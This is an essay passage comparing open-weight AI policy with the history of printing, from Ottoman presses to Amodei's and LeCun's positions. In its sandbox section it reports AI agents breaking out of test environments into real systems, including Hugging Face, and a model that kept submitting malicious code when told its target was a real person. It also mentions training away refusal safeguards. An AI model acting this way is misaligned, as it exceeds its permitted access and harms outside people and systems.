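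The authorities sometimes acted against these presses, usually because of quarrels among Christians. In 1628 janissaries, the sultan's infantry, destroyed the Greek press after Jesuits, with the French embassy's support, complained that it was hostile to Islam. In 1701 the government closed an Armenian press for spreading Catholic teaching but left other Armenian printers alone.

A restriction on Arabic script alone is more likely, and LeCun gave this version in 2024. Sabev cites two European travellers who reported that Istanbul's Jewish printers were not allowed to use Arabic type. He also quotes a Jewish book collector who planned in 1634 to print an Arabic text in Hebrew letters "because the Turks do not want it". Whatever the rule was, it did not stop all printing in Arabic script. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes tax receipts from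 the 1690s printed in Arabic script from carved blocks, which may have been the government's own or forgeries. From 1706, Christians in Aleppo printed religious books in Arabic type.

### Müteferrika's press

İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam from Transylvania who served the sultan as a diplomat, opened the first press for Muslim readers. He had experimented for about eight years with help from a Jewish printer named Jona, according to Sabev (2019), *Formation of Ottoman Print Culture (1726-1746)*. In 1726 he wrote a treatise on the benefits of printing and asked the government for permission and money. The grand vizier agreed, and the chief mufti, the empire's highest religious authority, issued a favourable legal opinion. In July 1727 the sultan authorized Müteferrika and his partner Said Efendi to print.

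*Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) explains that the mufti's opinion excluded books on Islamic law, theology, Qur'anic interpretation and the sayings of the Prophet. The opinion also appointed religious scholars to check the proofs. Müteferrika published sixteen works between 1729 and 1742, mostly dictionaries, histories and geographies.

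In 2002 Sabev found the inventory of Müteferrika's property, which officials drew up in April 1747, soon after his death. It shows how many copies he had failed to sell:

| Work | Year | Copies printed | Unsold in 1747 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic–Turkish dictionary | 1729 | 500 | 1 |
| Five works of history and travel | 1729–1730 | 3,700 | 1,114 |
| Turkish grammar in French | 1730 | 1,000 | 84 |
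| Katib Çelebi's world geography | 1732 | 500 | 249 |
| Katib Çelebi's historical calendar | 1733 | 500 | 226 |
| Naima's history | 1734 | 500 | 112 |

Müteferrika sold roughly 6,600 of the 9,200 copies of his first fifteen works, assuming the unrecorded print runs were also 500 copies each. That was respectable, given that many early European printers went bankrupt after one or two titles. But those sales took up to eighteen years, and unsold books and equipment made up about 80 percent of the value of his estate. Few people followed him into printing. Ayalon counts 24 titles and about 13,000 copies from Istanbul's Muslim presses between 1727 and 1800. European printers had produced some 30,000 titles, and at least fifteen million copies, by 1500.

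### Why the Ottomans printed so little

Several European visitors gave an explanation similar to the one about calligraphers that LeCun took from Omar Al Olama. The Italian soldier Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, who stayed in Istanbul around 1680, said that printing was not illegal but that the Turks avoided it to protect copyists' jobs. An account from 1747 reported that scribes and scholars had defeated a plan for a press in the previous century. The 1727 arrangement fits this explanation, since it left copyists the religious books that made up much of their work.

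It is less clear that scribes had the power to stop printing. Marsigli put their number at 80,000, which Ayalon calculates would have been about a third of Istanbul's working men. The scribes may not even have had a guild, and the scribes' guild in Paris delayed the press there by only about twenty years. Başaran shows that once the Ottoman government built up its own press in the 19th century, calligraphers worked on the design of its books.

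Coşgel and colleagues offer an explanation closer to LeCun's charge that rulers wanted to keep control. They argue that sultans depended on religious scholars to persuade people that the sultan had a right to rule and to tax. These scholars taught mainly by word of mouth, so cheap books would have weakened them.

In their model, a new technology can raise what a society produces from $S_0$ to $S_0\theta$. Here $\theta=1$ means that nobody uses it, and $\theta^*$ is its most productive use. The ruler collects a share $\beta_0 e^{\gamma\theta}$, and $\gamma$ is negative if the technology weakens the ruler's legitimacy. Tax revenue is therefore

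$$R(\theta)=\beta_0 S_0\,\theta e^{\gamma\theta}$$

Revenue rises with $\theta$ only while $1+\gamma\theta$ is positive, which gives the ruler three possible policies. Suppose the best use of the press would double output, so $\theta^*=2$. If $\gamma$ is −0.3, the ruler gains from every use and allows them all. If it is −0.8, revenue peaks at $\theta=-1/\gamma=1.25$, so the ruler allows only some uses and society gets a quarter of the possible benefit. If it is −1.2, any use reduces revenue, so the ruler bans the press.

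The economists use this to explain why the Ottomans quickly adopted guns, which increased their territory and their power to collect taxes. They argue that European kings could accept print because they already relied less on the Church. By the 18th century the Ottoman religious establishment had lost some of its standing and sultans relied more on provincial notables, so a press was less dangerous to the sultans.

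The model shows that a sultan could have had a reason to restrict print, but not that any sultan did, because nobody has measured $\gamma$. The economists accept that the early decrees are doubtful and infer a restriction from other evidence, such as the wording of the 1727 permission. They also suggest that sultans feared something like the Reformation. That might explain why a restriction lasted, but not why Bayezid or Selim would have imposed one, because Luther's protest began only in 1517. Religious scholars were less hostile than this account implies. Sixteen senior scholars endorsed Müteferrika's treatise, and many scholars bought his books.

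**Demand was weak.** In the 1590s the Medici press in Rome printed Arabic works by Muslim scholars, partly for sale in the Ottoman Empire. An 18th-century inventory still listed 810 copies of Avicenna's medical textbook and 1,967 of an edition of Euclid. The French scholar Antoine Galland saw an Istanbul bookseller struggle to sell the printed Avicenna, although manuscripts of the same work cost far more. Sabev examined the estates of Istanbul's ruling class from 1724 to 1747 and found only 335 people who had owned more than three books.

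Most Europeans were also illiterate when printing began, so illiteracy alone cannot explain the difference. Demand also depended on which books printers could offer. Ottoman readers mainly bought religious books, which Müteferrika was not allowed to print. In the 1870s and 1880s the calligrapher Osman Zeki Bey printed 6,000 copies of the Qur'an in a single run, and he and his sons made a fortune.

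Arabic letters join together and change shape depending on their position in a word, so a printer needs many more pieces of type than for Latin script. Missionaries who took a press to Iran in the late 1620s brought 349 different Arabic pieces. Titleman cites the type historian Titus Nemeth, who suggests that the difficulty of casting and setting Arabic type may have kept a market from developing. Early European editions were also full of mistakes, which offended Muslim readers, especially in the Qur'an. Lithography, a later method that could reproduce a page of handwriting, avoided the need for type, and the first officially approved Ottoman Qur'an, in 1874, used it. But Italian printers had managed Arabic type since 1514, so the script made printing slower and more expensive without preventing it.

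Ayalon points out that any explanation has to cover the years after 1727, when printers had permission and equipment but still produced very little. Scribes and religious politics can help explain why the government kept religious books off the press. Low demand for other books and the cost of Arabic type better explain why so few people tried to print what was allowed. The government probably held printing back, but mostly by keeping printers from selling religious books, their best market.

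### Did late printing hold the empire back?

Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* gives the best case that late printing held back the Ottoman lands. The researchers found that European regions that had spent longer under Ottoman rule had fewer printers and universities in the 18th and 19th centuries, and have lower incomes and less education today. In Romania, illiteracy in the 1860s was about 20 percentage points higher in formerly Ottoman areas than in formerly Habsburg ones. The researchers attribute much of this to late printing, though they think mass literacy also required schools.

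Romania is an awkward example, however, because Wallachia and Moldavia, which paid tribute to the sultan, had presses from the 16th and 17th centuries. They printed mostly church books, and literacy stayed low. Istanbul's Jews had presses for more than two centuries before Müteferrika without having a scientific revolution. China had printed books for centuries before Gutenberg and did not have one either.

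LeCun's timing is also doubtful. In *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science* (2016), the economist Eric Chaney counted surviving books and found that the share on scientific subjects was already falling in the 12th century. A lack of printing cannot have caused a decline that began three hundred years before the press existed, although printing might have helped to reverse it.

Dittmar could compare hundreds of cities that were alike in many ways but lay at different distances from Mainz. No comparison as good exists for the Ottoman Empire. Wages in Istanbul were already well below those of north-western Europe in the early 16th century, and historians put literacy in the empire at 2 or 3 percent as late as 1800. Poverty and low literacy could have held back learning and left printers with few customers, so late printing may have been partly a result of the empire's difficulties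 as well as a cause.

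## How open AI models compare with printing presses

The history of print can guide policy on open AI models only if the models resemble printing presses in relevant ways. LeCun's comparison depends on what the proposed rules would restrict, what the technology can do, whether anyone can undo a release, and who can afford to build the technology.

### What critics of open weights ask for

LeCun accuses Amodei of trying to make open models illegal, but Amodei's public proposals are narrower. At a Senate hearing in July 2023, Amodei said that the risks of the open models then available were "relatively limited" and that he was not sure he objected to those models. He was worried about the next two or three years, when he expected leading models would become capable of helping people misuse biology. He wanted tests to catch such dangers before release, so that "there's basically prior restraint"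 (official hearing record, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).

"Prior restraint" is the American legal term for stopping a publication before it appears, the practice Milton attacked in *Areopagitica*. Amodei's wording supports LeCun's comparison more than Amodei probably intended.

In the post that Anthropic published on July 27, 2026, Amodei opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models. Criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, he wrote, so a ban would protect AI companies from competition without stopping misuse. He asked instead for three measures:

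- tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- action against industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs
- mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for less capable ones

He added that testing would work only if it were global, so China would have to take part. In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing that governments be able to block risky training.

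Members of Congress have taken up some of these ideas. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September three senators were drafting a bill to let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court, but the senators had not yet published the bill's text. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that a House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. A shutdown order would have little effect on copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

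Other American proposals target Chinese models. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building an American open-weight alternative, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. A bill that advanced in September would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The United States had no blanket ban on Chinese open models as of mid-October, as Zhou (2026) explained in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

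The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some documentation duties, but developers of the most capable models, open or closed, must assess and reduce serious risks. These developers do not need official approval before releasing a model.

LeCun is therefore wrong about what Amodei has publicly asked for, but a power to block releases would have much in common with pre-publication licensing. Officials could stop a model by delaying its approval, as licensers could with a book. Large companies can afford testing more easily than small ones, and established firms can benefit from such rules, as the Stationers' Company did. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

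The main difference is that an English licenser read a book for its opinions, whereas a safety test measures whether a model can help with, say, a cyberattack. A model could pass whatever its politics, but only while the tests stay narrow. Amodei told the senators that a system that began by testing for one thing could eventually test for "a much, much wider range of concerns", and he included misinformation among the risks. Officials who test for misinformation have to decide what is true, which is much closer to what the licensers did.

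A rule that treats open and closed models alike could also be harder on open ones. The developer of a closed model can rely partly on monitoring, but a developer that publishes weights has to show that the model is safe even after users alter it. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) makes this kind of complaint in the rest of its headline, accusing the company of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". Amodei answers that testing should determine whether open models are riskier, and that new training methods may make them safer. An article in Tech Policy Press takes a similar position, calling a ban on open models a terrible idea but seeing no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk.

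### What a press cannot do

Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian, objects to comparisons between AI and print in *Nexus* (2024). He argues that a press could copy a book but could not write one or decide which books to print, whereas AI can make decisions and produce new ideas. If he is right, the history of print is a poor guide to AI's effects.

LeCun answers that language models mostly store and retrieve what people already know. This claim has been harder to maintain since September 8, 2026, when OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) also reports a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI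 denies having seen that work.

In October an internal Anthropic model produced a proof that overturned two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Nobody could have found these proofs in a library, even if people supplied some of the ideas behind them.

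LeCun can point to his exception for mathematics and coding, but "a little bit" of invention now looks like an understatement. The exception for coding also matters because agents act on other computers largely by writing and running code, and that is the ability that worries security experts most.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents, which he considered "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked, but their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

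Some evidence supports LeCun. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave them internet access. Better sandboxes would have prevented the break-ins, but Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly.

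After one of Anthropic's models submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test, the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not make the model attack less often, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The result suggests that confusion about the simulation was not the whole problem.

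These incidents all involved closed models, so they do not show that open ones cause more harm. But if safety depends on competent sandboxes, as LeCun's explanation implies, and leading AI companies have failed to build them, it is hard to expect everyone who downloads a capable model to do better.

LeCun expects future AI systems to have safety built into their design, as jetliners do. Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, who interviewed him in 2025, pointed out that governments regulate aviation heavily and AI very little. LeCun conceded that designing objectives and guardrails to prevent dangerous behaviour was "not a solved problem", according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025).

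How well the comparison works depends on what people use a model for. A student who asks a model to explain photosynthesis is using it much like a reference book, but a company that lets the same model run software on its behalf is using it in a way that has no equivalent in the history of print.

### Harm and recall

Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied its weights, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) emphasizes. Banned books were hard to suppress for the same reason, and weights are even harder to suppress because copying a file takes no paper, type or workers.

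A closed model is easy to withdraw. After the Commerce Department's order in June, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers worldwide because it could not check each user's nationality, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). That power is valuable if a model is dangerous, but it also lets one government take a tool away from people in every country overnight, which neither the popes nor the sultans could have done with a book.

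Print has no close equivalent to removing a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can train a model to stop refusing. The House committees put the cost of this at a few thousand dollars of computing. A book's reader also has to do work that a model can do for its user.

Weights that cannot be recalled are a problem only if they let people do serious harm. Researchers therefore look at marginal risk, the harm that an open model adds beyond what people could already do. If a criminal could get equally good help from a textbook, a search engine or an existing model, releasing a new model adds little risk.

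The best experiment on whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology supports LeCun, at least for models from the middle of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory with AI help or with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core set, compared with nearly 7 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be chance. Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 to aim to have restraints in place by 2025 or 2026, and this result suggests that novices, at least, were not yet getting the help he feared.

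The trial does not rule out a moderate effect, however. Few people in either group finished, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers did not test trained biologists, who might use the advice better, and models have improved a great deal since.

The evidence on hacking is more worrying. The House committees report that in September 2026 an American AI company judged the newest open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu to be about as good at building complete attacks as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release. The American company competes with Zhipu, and the committees favour a tougher policy on China, so neither is neutral. But the US government's standards institute called Zhipu's model the most capable open model yet for cyber tasks.

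The committees also cite attacks on several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool running on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. This shows that criminals use open models, but their marginal risk depends on whether the attacker could have succeeded with other tools.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, says that open models help researchers and businesses, especially those with fewer resources. It also says that open models make misuse harder to prevent and trace, because users can remove the safeguards and run the models where nobody is monitoring them. These are good reasons to expect some added risk, but they don't establish how much.

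Assessments of marginal risk can also mislead if they compare each release only with the last. Each slightly better open model may add very little to what is already available, even if ten such releases add up to a large change. Comparing new models with what people could do before any of these releases would show the total change.

LeCun expects defenders to keep up with attackers, as they did with spam. His view is plausible for software, since open models also help people find and fix flaws. Amodei argues that biology may be different, because an attacker might act quickly while a defence against a new virus takes years. If he is right, the experience with spam would be little help in biology, and a policy that works for hacking could be disastrous there.

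### Who can build one

Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) says that Gutenberg produced what people would now call open-source technology, because others could copy and improve his design. Gutenberg did not intend them to copy it. Witnesses in a 1439 lawsuit in Strasbourg said that after a business partner died, Gutenberg sent someone to take apart a piece of equipment so that nobody could see how it worked. Historians are not certain that the equipment was for printing. He also tried to keep his methods private in Mainz, but the craftsmen who learned them took them elsewhere, which was more like an AI model being leaked than being openly released.

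A press was expensive, but private investors could afford one. Gutenberg borrowed 1,600 guilders from Johann Fust, a Mainz businessman, who sued him for repayment in 1455. Training a leading AI model costs far more. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that companies were spending tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars on the larger models they released openly. According to an article in Just Security, most governments, universities and startups cannot afford to build leading models. LeCun says the same of governments.

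Open weights solve part of this problem. A university can download a finished model, run it on its own computers and tune it for a local language without asking the developer, but it still cannot build the next model. A printer in 1480 could keep printing new books on the same press for many years, while the owner of an open model has to wait for a large company to release a better one. Meta's retreat from openness shows that companies may stop releasing open models.

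Chinese laboratories have become "the global default for open-weight AI", according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). The House committees say this is partly deliberate, and that state funds and cheap computing help developers offer low prices. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's best models. But nobody can take back weights that people already have, which makes open models hard to control and also protects their users from being cut off.

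LeCun does not see this as a contest between countries. When DeepSeek's success drew attention in 2025, he said open models were catching up with closed ones, which he thought mattered more than China catching up with the United States, according to 观察者网. He also told Thompson that twelve of the thirteen people who built the first Llama model were in Paris.

LeCun expects that two or three foundation models, which others build on, will eventually dominate, and that one or two of them will be open. The variety he wants would then have to come from how people tune those few models. Tuning can change a model's language and opinions, but the House committees warn that an adapted model can keep traits of the original without its users knowing where it came from. Project Tapestry, LeCun's plan to have many countries train a shared model, would address this better than another free release from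 a single company.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led a letter in July 2026 urging the US government not to restrict open models, and PPC Land counted 77 organisations among the signatories. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train and run AI, so it benefits if more companies do so. Google and OpenAI also signed, even though they sell closed models. Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory to refuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, builds models of the physical world for industry (Constantin, *'I think he's completely deluded'*, 2026), so he has less direct interest in free language models than he had at Meta.

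Anthropic has an interest in limiting open models, because a business that adopts one may stop paying for Claude. It also has investors to satisfy, having sold shares to the public in November for $81 billion, according to Faisal. But Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open models, which he would have had good reason to support if he wanted only to protect the company. Still, his proposals on chips and distillation would slow the Chinese companies whose cheap models compete with Anthropic's.
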